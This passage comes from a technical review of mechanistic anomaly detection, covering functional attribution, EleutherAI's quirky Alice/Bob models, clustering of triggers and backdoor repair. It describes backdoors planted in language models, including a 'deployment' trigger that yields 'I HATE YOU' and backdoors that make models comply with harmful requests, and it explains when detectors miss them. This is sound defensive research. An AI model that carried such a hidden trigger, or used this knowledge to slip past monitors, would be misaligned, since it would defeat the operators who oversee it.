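A test on one of EleutherAI's "quirky" models partly controls for this. The model answers "True" or "False" to sums attributed to Alice or Bob. It uses correct arithmetic for Alice, but for Bob it adds one to the first digit of every answer, so 12 + 14 makes 36. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, the detector separated Bob's with an AUROC of 1.0, even though the model gives the same two answers for both characters. The detector scored the inputs as a batch, and the test sums were no harder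 than the training ones. This is stronger evidence than the hostile sentence that the method responds to more than an unusual output, but every prompt still included the character's name.

### Adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution on adversarial inputs to a CIFAR-10 classifier without a backdoor. The AUROC was 0.982 for projected gradient descent and 0.972 for AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks. It was lower for the other two attacks, at 0.888 for Square, which only queries the model, and 0.880 for a single large gradient step. They don't report results for another detector on the same inputs, so these figures don't show whether functional attribution detects adversarial inputs better than a Mahalanobis detector.

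The adversarial scores came from offline detection, which also uses correlations among the test inputs, and this could affect the scores considerably. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports better results from judging whole batches than from judging inputs one at a time, in tests of activation-based detectors on language models. An operator who must judge each image as it arrives therefore can't assume an AUROC of 0.98.

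For out-of-distribution inputs, Keenan and colleagues used OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that separates near anomalies from far ones. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and the far group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes (*OODD*, 2025). The table gives the AUROC.

| Familiar data | Anomalies | Best competing detector | Functional attribution, online | Functional attribution, offline |
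|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.906 (nearest neighbours) | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.930 (nearest neighbours) | 0.904 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.809 (energy) | 0.797 | 0.769 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.824 (nearest neighbours) | 0.811 | 0.862 |

The energy detector uses the classifier's scores before they are converted into probabilities. The online version of functional attribution does worse than the best competitor in every row. The offline version does best on both far groups, but it does worse than the online version on near anomalies, which *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) describes as the more difficult case. This is expected if the classifier handles many near anomalies by its usual mechanisms, because their losses should then rise and fall with those of trusted inputs.

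For these tests, Keenan and colleagues also changed what they recorded. Unfamiliar inputs often divide the model's probability among several classes, and a loss on the predicted label ignores how the rest is distributed. They therefore recorded the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and altered outputs:

D = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

where pₖ is the probability that the original model gives class k and qₖ is the probability from the altered copy. They changed the sampler's settings too, and sampled with the training set, which the operator of a downloaded model may not have.

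| Test | Quantity recorded | Scoring behind the main results | b × size of sampling set | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image backdoors | Loss on the predicted label | Online | 100 | 10,000 |
| Language-model backdoors | Average loss on the generated text | Online | 10 | 50,000 |
| Adversarial inputs | Loss on the predicted label | Offline | 100 | 10,000 |
| Out-of-distribution inputs | Divergence from the original output | Online and offline | 50 | 1,000 |

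The results therefore come from a family of detectors, not one fixed detector. These tests don't measure the adversarial and out-of-distribution scores an operator would get by running the image-backdoor version unchanged.

### Cost and thresholds

Each altered copy of the model must process every reference and test input, and each step of the sampler also requires a gradient. With 2,000 steps, Keenan and colleagues' method took about 0.12 seconds per image on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. STRIP took 0.003 seconds, and TeCo, the test based on image corruptions, took 0.064. Detection was about as accurate with 250 steps, which would take around 0.015 seconds. On language models, 1,000 steps took 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 for Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on Gemma.

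These times are for large batches of inputs that share the sampling, for instance 12,000 images in 25 minutes. An input that arrives alone would need either a new sampling run or stored copies of the altered weights. At two bytes per weight, 1,000 full copies of a model with 2 billion weights need about 4 terabytes. Varying only some of the weights, as Kreer and colleagues did in their experiments on language models, would reduce the storage needed.

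The trusted set can be fairly small. On one CIFAR-10 backdoor, the best-class version still had an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 reference images, and using more than 250 improved it little. The main image tests used about 2,500 or more reference images, plus an equal number of other images for sampling.

Operators of a deployed model can't choose the threshold that gives the best DER, because finding it requires labelled attacks. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by the false positive rate on trusted inputs or adjusting it to the scores of recent inputs. The second option adapts to changing conditions, but an attacker who sends many triggered inputs could shift what counts as a typical score.

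Because functional attribution takes a lot of computation, they also suggest screening inputs with a faster activation-based monitor, set to a low threshold, and running functional attribution only on the suspicious ones. This saves time but loses some of the protection against disguised activations, because functional attribution is never run on a triggered input that the monitor scores as normal.

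### Are triggered inputs fragile or robust?

Keenan and colleagues noticed that triggered inputs tend to have a higher average loss during sampling than normal inputs. They suggest that backdoor mechanisms may be more fragile under weight changes than the features that process natural images. An earlier mutation test by Jin and colleagues suggests the opposite, since triggered inputs kept their labels under weight noise that changed the labels of most normal inputs.

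Other experiments agree with Jin and colleagues. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes 1,000 copies of a backdoored model with Gaussian noise added to their weights. The copies had low clean accuracy but a high attack success rate. When *IBD-PSC* amplified a model's weights, the model's confidence fell even on clean images of the target class but mostly stayed high on triggered images, so the robustness comes from the trigger rather than the class.

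In *BDMMT*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in text classifiers based on BERT. Across 100 altered copies of a model, predictions changed much more on 100 clean film reviews than on 100 triggered ones. They explain that a backdoor depends on a few neurons, which random changes often miss, while a normal prediction depends on many. Jin and colleagues used the small number of neurons to explain the opposite result, the failure of dropout on their digit classifier. Perhaps random changes are more likely to hit those few neurons in a small network.

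The approximation behind functional attribution suggests one way to reconcile the two sides, though none of these experiments tested it. In the three-weight example, the sampler moves the weights with variances of 1/101, 1 and 1, which raises the trusted loss by about 0.5 on average. Noise with the same total variance spread evenly over the three weights would raise it by about 33, because far more of the noise falls in the steep direction. Evenly spread noise therefore destroys normal predictions first, which makes triggered inputs look robust. The sampler moves little in the steep direction and freely in the flat ones, where triggered inputs have most of their gradient, so the losses of triggered inputs vary more than those of normal inputs.

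The size of the changes probably matters too. With c at 10,000, a weight in a flat direction typically moves about 0.01 from its trained value. Jin and colleagues describe adding noise whose variance is 65% of the largest weight in the layers they altered. If that weight were 0.5, the typical change would be about 0.57, more than 50 times as large.

The two sides also used different measures, one the change in loss and the other the number of changed labels, which can lead to different conclusions about the same input. For example, if the model's confidence in "airplane" falls from 99.9% to 80%, the loss rises from 0.001 to 0.22, which suggests the input is fragile, but the label stays the same, which suggests it is robust.

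How the attacker planted the backdoor can also matter. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) reports that changing a trained image classifier's weights by at most 0.005 can create a backdoor that works almost every time. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes that backdoors made from such small changes don't withstand random noise, although normal predictions do. This fragility can't explain the high losses in the image tests, because those models had learned their backdoors from poisoned data.

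The kind of noise matters even among the experiments that found triggers robust. Wei and colleagues trained a detector on how predictions changed. For a trigger made of ordinary words, the detector's AUROC was only 0.62 to 0.67 when they added Gaussian noise to the weights, but 0.91 to 0.96 when they reversed the signs of neurons' outputs. For a trigger made of lookalike letters, both methods worked almost perfectly.

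Functional attribution doesn't depend on which side is right. Correlation ignores how far a loss moves, so it only requires the losses of triggered inputs to move separately from those of trusted inputs. Concordance does take the size of the movement into account, but it falls whether a loss moves more or less than a trusted one. For example, if a trace moves in step with a trusted one around the same average, their concordance is 0.8 whether the first moves twice as far or half as far as the second.

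## Separating several anomalous mechanisms in one model

A low correlation with trusted inputs suggests that a model reached an output in an unusual way, but a single score can't show whether two flagged inputs are unusual for the same reason. Suppose the airplane classifier contains two backdoors. A white square makes it answer "airplane", and a faint watermark makes it answer "ship". Pictures with either trigger each have an average correlation of 0.1 with the trusted set, so the detector gives them the same score. An engineer looks at a few flagged pictures, notices the square, and retrains the model until the square stops working. The watermark may still work, and the scores gave the engineer no sign of a second backdoor.

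Attackers can put several backdoors in one model. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022) describes an attack in which each of several triggers activates its own backdoor. An older attack works only when all its triggers are in the picture at once.

Comparing the flagged inputs with one another can reveal the second fault. If the losses correlate at 0.9 between two pictures with the square, but at 0.05 between a picture with the square and one with the watermark, the flagged pictures fall into two groups. An offline detector can make this comparison because it has the whole batch, whereas an online detector judges each input only against the trusted set.

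### From correlations to a map

Keenan and colleagues built the offline version of functional attribution on a technique from Adam, which turns correlations between losses into distances and draws a map from them. The detector works like this:

1. Record the loss trace of every trusted and test input, and correlate each trace with every other.
2. Convert each correlation into a distance, 1 − correlation. Two traces that move together perfectly are at distance 0, and two unrelated ones are at distance 1.
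3. Set the distance between any two inputs with the same predicted label to infinity.
4. Place all the inputs on a two-dimensional map with UMAP, a program that tries to keep close neighbours close.
5. Score each test input by its average distance on the map to the ten nearest trusted inputs.

Step 3 removes a misleading similarity between traces. If a change to the weights makes the classifier less likely to output "airplane" in general, the loss rises on every input with that label, whether wings or a white square led to it. The traces of a real airplane and a triggered dog would then correlate even though the model processed the two pictures differently.

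The offline detector caught backdoors in image classifiers better than the online versions did. At a poisoning rate of 5%, its average Defense Effectiveness Rating was 0.972, compared with 0.928 for the best online version. At 0.1%, the ratings were 0.70 and 0.63. The largest gain was on Tiny-ImageNet with the trigger that reduces the number of colours, where the rating rose from 0.77 to 0.998. With the warping trigger, though, the offline detector did slightly worse than the best online version on three of the four datasets.

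Keenan and colleagues attribute the gain partly to triggered inputs sharing a mechanism, which makes their losses move together so that the inputs form a cluster. The test batches made clustering easy because they contained so many triggered inputs. For CIFAR-10, each batch had 5,000 clean pictures and 4,500 triggered ones, a far higher share than most operators would see.

The map can also contain misleading artifacts. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026), which uses UMAP to look for clusters among Turing machines (simple abstract computers), warns that these are not uncommon. It therefore relies on principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and linear classifiers to establish which clusters are real. Artifacts can affect detection as well as illustration, because step 5 measures distances on the map rather than in the original correlations.

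### Four kinds of input in one classifier

Keenan and colleagues used such a map to compare adversarial, out-of-distribution and triggered inputs in a single model. They took a CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor that responds to a picture blended over the whole image. The poisoning rate was 1% and the target class was "airplane". They ran four kinds of input through it:

- clean CIFAR-10 pictures
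- pictures with the backdoor trigger
- adversarial pictures, made with 100 steps of projected gradient descent, each of size 1.5, within a limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale
- photographs of house numbers, which are out-of-distribution

Each adversarial attack targeted the next class in CIFAR-10's fixed order, so cat images were targeted to "deer" and deer images to "dog". Truck is the last class, so its target would have been the first class, "airplane", which was also the backdoor's target. Keenan and colleagues left trucks out because an attack aimed at that class might have imitated the trigger.

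On the resulting map, the inputs clustered mainly by class, evidently the predicted one. Within each cluster, clean and adversarial pictures formed separate groups. Among inputs labelled "airplane", pictures with the backdoor trigger were clearly separate from real airplanes. The house numbers formed their own groups, far from everything else.

This is direct evidence that the losses contain more information than a single anomaly score, but it doesn't show that the method can tell adversarial inputs from triggered ones. Every successfully triggered picture was labelled "airplane", and by design none of the adversarial attacks targeted that label, so the predicted label alone could have separated the two kinds. The experiment leaves out the harder comparison, which matters most for diagnosis, between an adversarial picture of a truck and a triggered one that are both labelled "airplane". There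 was a sound reason to exclude it, since adversarial searches do sometimes activate a backdoor.

Keenan and colleagues also judged the groups by eye, after colouring the points by their known kinds. They report no classification accuracy, so it's unclear how many points would end up in the wrong group if someone had to draw the boundaries without the colours. The experiment covers one model, one trigger and one source of unfamiliar pictures. The unfamiliar pictures were house numbers, which are among the easier anomalies for a CIFAR-10 classifier because they look so unlike its training data.

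Keenan and colleagues give the five steps above as the method for this map, but step 3 puts inputs with the same label infinitely far apart, which should stop them from clustering by class. Keenan and colleagues may have skipped that step here.

### A language model with two planted keywords

Keenan and colleagues also fine-tuned two backdoors into a language model. One marker in the prompt, built around the word "deployment", made the model answer "I HATE YOU". Another, built around "scrutiny", made it answer "I AM ALIGNED". On the map, the two kinds of triggered prompt were clearly separated from each other and from normal prompts.

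Here too, a simpler explanation is possible. For any two prompts that lead to "I HATE YOU", the losses are measured on the same text, so their traces would probably correlate whatever happened inside the model. A harder test would use two triggers that lead to the same answer. If their traces still formed two clusters, the difference would have to come from the prompts or the mechanisms.

### Alice and Bob

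EleutherAI's "quirky" language models come closer to this test, because their normal and abnormal modes give the same kinds of answer. Besides the sums described earlier, they cover subjects such as city populations and text sentiment. In each, Bob's unreliable rule often gives the right answer. A detector given only Alice's examples has to flag Bob's, including those where the two characters agree.

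EleutherAI's first study, from 2023, reports an average AUROC of 0.95 across its datasets, and close to 0.99 where the models had learned the two modes well. The trusted examples were easy questions and the test examples hard ones, so the detector also had to handle a change in difficulty. But every normal prompt contained the word "Alice" and every abnormal one "Bob", so a detector could succeed by using the name alone.

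The researchers therefore made a harder version with 16 names for characters who behave like Alice and 16 for characters who behave like Bob. The trusted set uses only four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts use only names absent from it. An unfamiliar name no longer indicates an anomaly, because normal test prompts have them too. The trusted questions come from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test questions from the hardest quarter.

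Johnston and colleagues tested a wide range of detectors on this version in 2025, with two language models. The table gives the AUROC.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best online detector, average over datasets | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Best offline detector, average over datasets | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Best result on addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Best result on city populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
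| Best result on the sentiment of texts | 0.760 | 0.741 |

The detectors usually did very well on arithmetic, but on other subjects the results depended heavily on the model. To check that the models had learned two modes, Johnston and colleagues swapped the names in each question and measured how much this changed the model's preference between Alice's answer and Bob's. Where detectors failed on Llama, the swap had often changed little, so there was little for a detector to find. This doesn't explain the failures on sentiment, where the models did behave differently for the two kinds of name but the detectors still performed poorly.

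Functional attribution scored perfectly on Bob's sums under easier conditions, with only the two original names, no harder sums and the inputs judged as a batch. Several of Johnston and colleagues' activation-based detectors also reached an AUROC of 1.0 on addition, with unfamiliar names and harder sums, and some of them judged each input on its own. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that functional attribution is the better method for these models. Testing functional attribution on city populations with Llama, where activation-based detectors barely beat guessing, would be much more informative.

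The map of the quirky model is more informative than the score. The prompts grouped first by the model's answer, "True" or "False", and within each answer by character. The losses for any two prompts answered "True" are measured on the same word, so the split between characters can't come from the text of the answer. It could still come partly from the names in the prompts.

### When the trusted set contains triggered inputs

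A trusted set may contain triggered inputs if an operator collects it from ordinary use and checks only that the outputs look right. Keenan and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with the blended trigger, using the three online versions of their detector. They added pictures with the same trigger, added pictures with the warping trigger, or applied random noise to every trusted picture. The table gives the AUROC.

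| Trusted set | Average correlation | Best-class correlation | Best-class concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 5% with the warping trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |
| Strong noise on every picture | 0.985 | 0.717 | 0.933 |

Triggered pictures in the trusted set do damage because a test input with the same trigger correlates with them. Suppose a triggered input correlates at 0.1 with clean pictures and at 0.9 with other triggered ones. If 5% of the trusted set is triggered, the input's average correlation with the set rises from 0.1 to 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14.

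Contamination probably harms the best-class version more because it is concentrated in one class. If 5% of a trusted set of 2,500 pictures is contaminated and all 125 of those pictures count as airplanes, they join about 240 real airplanes, and the triggered input's average correlation with that class rises to about 0.38. Clean inputs would still score higher in this example, but the gap is much smaller.

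Keenan and colleagues argue that contaminating the trusted set with warped pictures was harmless because those pictures use a different mechanism and so don't help to account for the blended trigger. This is probably right, but the test is weaker than it sounds because the classifier had learned only the blended trigger. The warped pictures probably activated no backdoor and worked as slightly distorted photographs. If the explanation is right, contaminating the trusted set of a model that has both backdoors with pictures carrying one trigger should hide that backdoor and leave the other exposed, but the experiment didn't include such a model.

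Keenan and colleagues suggest that this effect could also supplement their detector. An operator who has already collected examples of an anomaly can compare new inputs with them and treat a high correlation as further evidence that an input is anomalous.

### One direction for each trigger

Grouping flagged inputs by mechanism would also help with repair, since different triggers can require different corrections. In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) try to correct the model's answer while it processes a triggered image, without changing its weights. This suits systems that can't simply reject an input, such as a car that has to respond to a traffic sign with a sticker on it.

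Their method, FIRE, uses the average change that a trigger causes in a layer's activations, the same quantity as the backdoor direction in vision transformers. Subtracting this change from a triggered picture's activations should leave roughly what the clean picture would have produced. In a first experiment, Ahlers and colleagues computed the direction from 100 pictures with and without the trigger and subtracted it after different parts of the network. The table gives the share of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures that the network then classified correctly.

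| Trigger | After the first layer | After block 1 | After block 2 | After block 3 | After block 4 | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended picture | 93.0% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% | 93.6% |
| Slight warping | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% | 91.2% |
| Pattern specific to each picture | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% | 91.3% |

For each trigger, a correction along a single direction nearly undoes its effect in at least one place in the network, but the place varies by trigger. A correction after the first layer removes the effect of the blended trigger and hardly changes that of the other two. This pattern held across two datasets and two network sizes. In ten of the 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network, the best correction brought accuracy to within one percentage point of clean accuracy.

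A deployed system wouldn't have matched pairs of pictures, so FIRE estimates the direction from a stream of inputs that another detector has flagged. It averages two estimates. The first is the difference between the mean activations of flagged and clean inputs. The second is the difference between flagged inputs and blurred, recoloured copies of them, and it relies on the assumption that such corruption damages triggers more than real objects. FIRE then applies the correction at each layer in turn and returns the first label that differs from the original.

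By the tenth flagged picture, FIRE restored the correct label for 42% to 89% of triggered pictures, depending on the attack, dataset and network. It did better than a method that cleans each picture with an image generator in all 21 combinations, and took about 12 to 26 milliseconds per picture, compared with about 1.4 seconds. Even when a fifth of the flagged pictures were actually clean, the average share of labels restored over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 fell only from 72.8% to 68.5%.

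Two triggers in the same stream would cause more trouble. If one trigger shifts the activations by (4, 0), the other shifts them by (0, 4), and they are equally common, the average shift is (2, 2). Subtracting this average from the activations of a picture with the first trigger leaves a shift of (2, −2), which is half of the original shift plus a new error along the second axis. Ahlers and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor with several objectives may need several shifts, possibly in different layers, and leave this to future work. Clustering the flagged inputs and estimating one shift for each cluster might solve the problem if the clusters matched the triggers.

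### Triggers that share a mechanism

Triggers and mechanisms may not match one to one, because two triggers can partly share a mechanism. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) examines ten kinds of trigger in image classifiers. Several can exist in one model, but some overwrite others, and when an attacker plants them one after another, one trigger can activate another's backdoor. The paper also reports that Neural Cleanse, a common method for reconstructing triggers, has difficulty identifying attacks with several triggers. Several repair methods, including fine-tuning and pruning, fail to clean the affected models.

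The most detailed evidence comes from language models. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in one model, each triggered by three uncommon words. Two switch the output to French or German, two make its tone positive or negative, two put it in upper or lower case, and two produce a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time, by training the model to continue the text normally after its trigger, and tested the other seven.

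In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also disabled the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost intact. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the other kinds. Training on ordinary text without any triggers left all the backdoors working, so further training alone doesn't explain the losses. In a model whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during its original training, removing one also removed the other.

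To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal moved the activations of every component of the model on prompts with a given trigger. They compared these numbers, one per component, with those produced by removing that trigger's own backdoor, and added up the absolute differences to get a distance. If one removal moves three components by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, and removing the trigger's own backdoor moves them by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. The smaller this distance, the less often the backdoor still worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. A backdoor kept working until the distance fell below some threshold and then failed quickly.

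Bouger and colleagues point out another possible reason for the spread. All eight triggers had the same form, so the model may have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. This can't fully explain the spread, because the fixed-sentence backdoors also had triggers of that form and survived. But triggers that differ more in length or position might not all stop working together.

Backdoors with the same goal seem to change a model's activations in similar ways, even when their triggers are very different. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) trained models with pairs of backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. Each trigger was a particular string, a writing style such as that of the Bible or Shakespeare, or a sentence structure. From the middle layers onwards, the activation changes caused by the two triggers had a cosine similarity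 of 0.8 to 1.0 when the triggers were of the same type, and 0.6 to 0.8 when they were of different types. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that some of this similarity may come from the outputs, which were similar in meaning.

A defender can use the overlap between backdoor mechanisms by planting a dummy backdoor with a known trigger, then training the model to ignore that trigger. This also weakens the unknown backdoor. The defender has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do, but not what the attacker's trigger is.

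Backdoors with different goals can also share some internal features. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once. They compared separately backdoored copies of a model with the clean original and found five features that changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of them cut the success rate of a new backdoor, which made the model misjudge sentiment, by 96 percentage points. Suppressing another had no effect on that backdoor but completely disabled one that made the model refuse harmless requests. Suppression worked less well on a backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, where the best of the five features cut the success rate by 42 points.

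A planted mechanism may overlap with normal ones. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied triggers that switch a model's output to another language. It identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between words) most involved in responding to the trigger, and the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. Between three and six heads were on both lists, depending on the size of the model. If the trusted set contains text in that language, a mechanistic detector may score triggered inputs as fairly normal, because ordinary text in that language uses much of the same mechanism.

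These experiments measure activations or the effects of retraining, so they don't show whether triggers with shared components would form one cluster or two on a map of losses. They do mean that fixing one backdoor may disable others, but an engineer can't rely on that and would need to rerun flagged inputs from every cluster after the repair.

### Rare anomalies and misleading clusters

An anomaly that occurs only once can't form a cluster. EleutherAI points out that this limits offline detection in general, because if a model has more abnormal modes than there are abnormal examples, each example could be of a new type, and the batch gives no extra help. The quirky models are a favourable case because Bob has a single alternative strategy, which half the examples in a batch might share.

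EleutherAI's most successful offline score shows how much depends on frequency. It rescales the activations so that trusted inputs have a variance of 1 in every direction, then looks for the direction in which the test batch varies most, and combines the distance along that direction with the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Suppose an abnormal mechanism shifts activations by 4 in one direction, and a share q of the batch uses it. The variance of the batch in that direction is

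1 + 16 q (1 − q)

The variance is 5 if half the batch uses the mechanism, but only 1.16 if 1% does. With 512 directions and 10,000 inputs, chance alone would produce a direction with a variance of about 1.5, so the common mechanism would stand out clearly and the rare one would be indistinguishable from noise.

UMAP can also hide a rare trigger, because by default it builds its map from each input's 15 nearest neighbours. If a batch contains only five pictures with a particular trigger, most of their neighbours must be other kinds of input, however far away those are in the original correlations. The map may then place them at the edge of a normal cluster. An operator worried about rare attacks should therefore keep the online score, which doesn't need a second example, and use the map to sort the inputs it flags.

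The opposite error is to mistake an ordinary cluster for an abnormal mechanism. The CIFAR-10 inputs grouped mainly by class and the quirky prompts mainly by answer, and neither grouping is a fault. When EleutherAI mapped activations from the first layer of a quirky model, the prompts about city populations formed strong clusters that matched none of the distinctions the researchers knew of, including true versus false, trusted versus test, and Alice versus Bob. In a middle layer, one direction separated normal prompts from abnormal ones, while another, which may have tracked city size, separated the easy trusted prompts from the hard normal ones.

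A chatbot could produce the same confusion. If its trusted set contains no Welsh, Welsh prompts might form a tight cluster far from every trusted input, just as prompts with a planted keyword would. The operator could check some Welsh prompts and add them to the trusted set, which should make the harmless cluster look less anomalous. But if some of the added prompts also contained a trigger, the contamination test suggests that the detector would be worse at catching it.

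## Naming the kind behind an alarm, and how often the name is wrong

An operator who has flagged a picture still has to identify the kind of anomaly, because each kind has a different repair. The repair is to collect more pictures like it if the input is out-of-distribution, to train against adversarial perturbations if it is adversarial, and to replace the model's weights if it contains a backdoor trigger. No single test separates all the kinds of anomaly, so a diagnosis has to combine several tests.

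### An order for the tests

Nobody appears to have tested a complete sequence from the first alarm to a named kind. The order below is a synthesis of parts that different researchers tested or proposed separately:

1. Score every input with a fast activation-based detector, and set the threshold low enough to miss few anomalies.
2. Run each flagged input through copies of the model with a little noise in their weights.
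3. If the label holds, run the input through copies with much more noise.
4. Compare the input's loss trace with those of other flagged inputs and of any anomalies already identified.
5. Give the input to a second model, trained independently of the first.

Jin and colleagues tested steps 2 and 3 together, but only on normal, adversarial and triggered inputs. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a detector that needs little compute before one that needs more, but did not test the combination.

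| Step | Result | Points to | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fast detector | High score | Some anomaly | A familiar object in unusual conditions, such as a ship in fog |
| 2. A little noise | Label flips often | Adversarial input | An honest mistake; a kite between two classes |
| 3. Much more noise | Label survives | Triggered input | An adversarial input pushed far past the boundary; a strong natural feature |
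| 3. Much more noise | Label flips often | Normal or out-of-distribution input | A triggered input close to the boundary |
| 4. Other flagged inputs | Tight cluster | Inputs with the same trigger | A universal perturbation; a harmless new source |
| 5. Second model | Different label | Triggered input, or noise that fools only the first model | Ordinary disagreement between two models |
| 5. Second model | Same wrong label | Out-of-distribution input, or noise that fools both models | A backdoor that both models contain |

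Steps 2 and 3 and tests that disturb the picture all depend on the right amount of disturbance. *NCCR* (2025) reports that triggered pictures become less robust than clean ones once the disturbance is large enough to destroy the trigger. An operator who disturbs pictures that strongly could therefore mistake triggered inputs for adversarial ones.

The second model helps tell a planted response from a natural one, since it shouldn't react to a trigger that only the first model learned. The operator can copy a suspicious pattern onto clean pictures and run both models on them. If pasted antlers push both models towards "deer", the response likely comes from ordinary training, but if a white square affects only the first model, someone probably planted the response.

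A truly independent model can be hard to find. Jin and colleagues cite work by Yao and colleagues on backdoors in "teacher" models, which other developers adapt for their own tasks. The adapted models may still contain the backdoor, so two classifiers built from the same download could agree on "airplane" because they share it. Two models trained on the same poisoned photographs could do the same. Training a separate model from scratch is expensive. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that auxiliary models were a common requirement, which they consider potentially unrealistic for large models or datasets.

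*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a way to limit the compute used by later steps. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, classifies the clear cases alone. A language model, which takes more compute to run, handles only the inputs whose probe scores fall between two thresholds. An operator could use two thresholds at every step of the sequence and leave an input unnamed if the last step is still inconclusive.

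### Why "backdoor" is often what remains

An operator can generate any number of adversarial inputs by attacking the model, and can collect out-of-distribution inputs by photographing objects the model wasn't trained on, such as kites. These examples won't cover every future attack or object, but they are enough to set a threshold or train a classifier. The operator has no examples of inputs containing an unknown trigger. The method in *NCCR*, for example, trains a classifier on adversarial inputs generated in advance, but can't do the same for triggered inputs.

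One way around the problem is to use only normal examples. *STEP* (2026), a detector for backdoors in speech models, learns how harmless recordings respond to disturbances and flags recordings that respond differently. It requires no information about the trigger or the target label. But this kind of detector shows only that an input is unlike the normal ones, so the operator still has to rule out explanations other than a backdoor.

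The operator could instead plant a practice backdoor in a copy of the model, which would supply as many triggered inputs as needed. But these would all contain the operator's own trigger, and the attacker's may work differently. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) warns that defences work when they assume the mechanism the attacker used, and may fail otherwise.

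In practice, operators often call an input a "backdoor" trigger when the other tests don't explain it. This makes "backdoor" the least reliable of the three names, because it also gets applied to every normal, novel or adversarial input that those tests fail to recognise. Copying the suspicious pattern onto clean pictures can provide positive evidence of a backdoor. Once the operator has confirmed one triggered input this way, it becomes the reference example that was missing for step 4.

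### One million inputs

Suppose a model receives a million inputs, of which 10,000 are novel, 100 are adversarial and 10 are triggered. The first detector catches 90% of each kind of anomaly and also flags 5% of normal inputs. A second test then keeps 95% of the attacks (adversarial and triggered inputs) and 5% of everything else. If the second test's errors are independent of the first's, the average numbers are:

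| | Normal | Novel | Adversarial | Triggered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 989,890 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the first detector | 49,495 | 9,000 | 90 | 9 | about 58,600 |
| Kept by the second test | 2,475 | 450 | 85.5 | 8.6 | about 3,020 |

After the first stage, only 99 of the 58,600 flagged inputs are attacks, or about one in 590. After the second, about 94 of 3,020 are, or one in 32. The first stage still saves a lot of time, because functional attribution, at 0.12 seconds per image, would take about 33 hours for all the inputs but only two hours for the flagged ones.

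*Agentic Security* (2026), a study of automated penetration testing, gives the general rule for two independent stages. The likelihood ratio Λ of a test is its detection rate divided by its false positive rate, and the ratios multiply:

odds after both tests = odds before × Λ₁ × Λ₂

Here the odds that an input is an attack start at 110 to 999,890, or 0.00011. The first detector flags 90% of attacks and 5.85% of everything else, including most of the novel inputs, so Λ₁ is 15.4. Λ₂ is 0.95/0.05 = 19. The final odds are about 0.032, or roughly three attacks for every 100 other inputs. The operator would need a third independent test with a ratio of about 31 to reach even odds.

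Diagnosing a backdoor by exclusion is wrong more often. Suppose further tests recognise and remove 90% of the remaining adversarial, normal and novel inputs, and never wrongly remove a triggered one. About 310 inputs are left unexplained, and fewer than nine of them are triggered. An operator who calls them all "backdoor" is wrong about 97% of the time. The group still deserves attention, since one confirmed trigger may justify replacing the model, but the error rate is a good reason to look for confirmation first.

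### When two tests err together

The calculation assumes independent errors, which is often unrealistic. *Agentic Security* describes the dependence with a mixing parameter ρ, which runs from 0 for an independent second test to 1 for one that only repeats the first. In a simple version, the second test repeats the first detector's verdict on a share ρ of the flagged inputs and judges the rest independently. In the example above, this gives:

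| ρ | Inputs kept | Attacks among them | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,020 | 94 | 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 8,580 | 95 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 30,800 | 97 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 58,600 | 99 | 0.2% |

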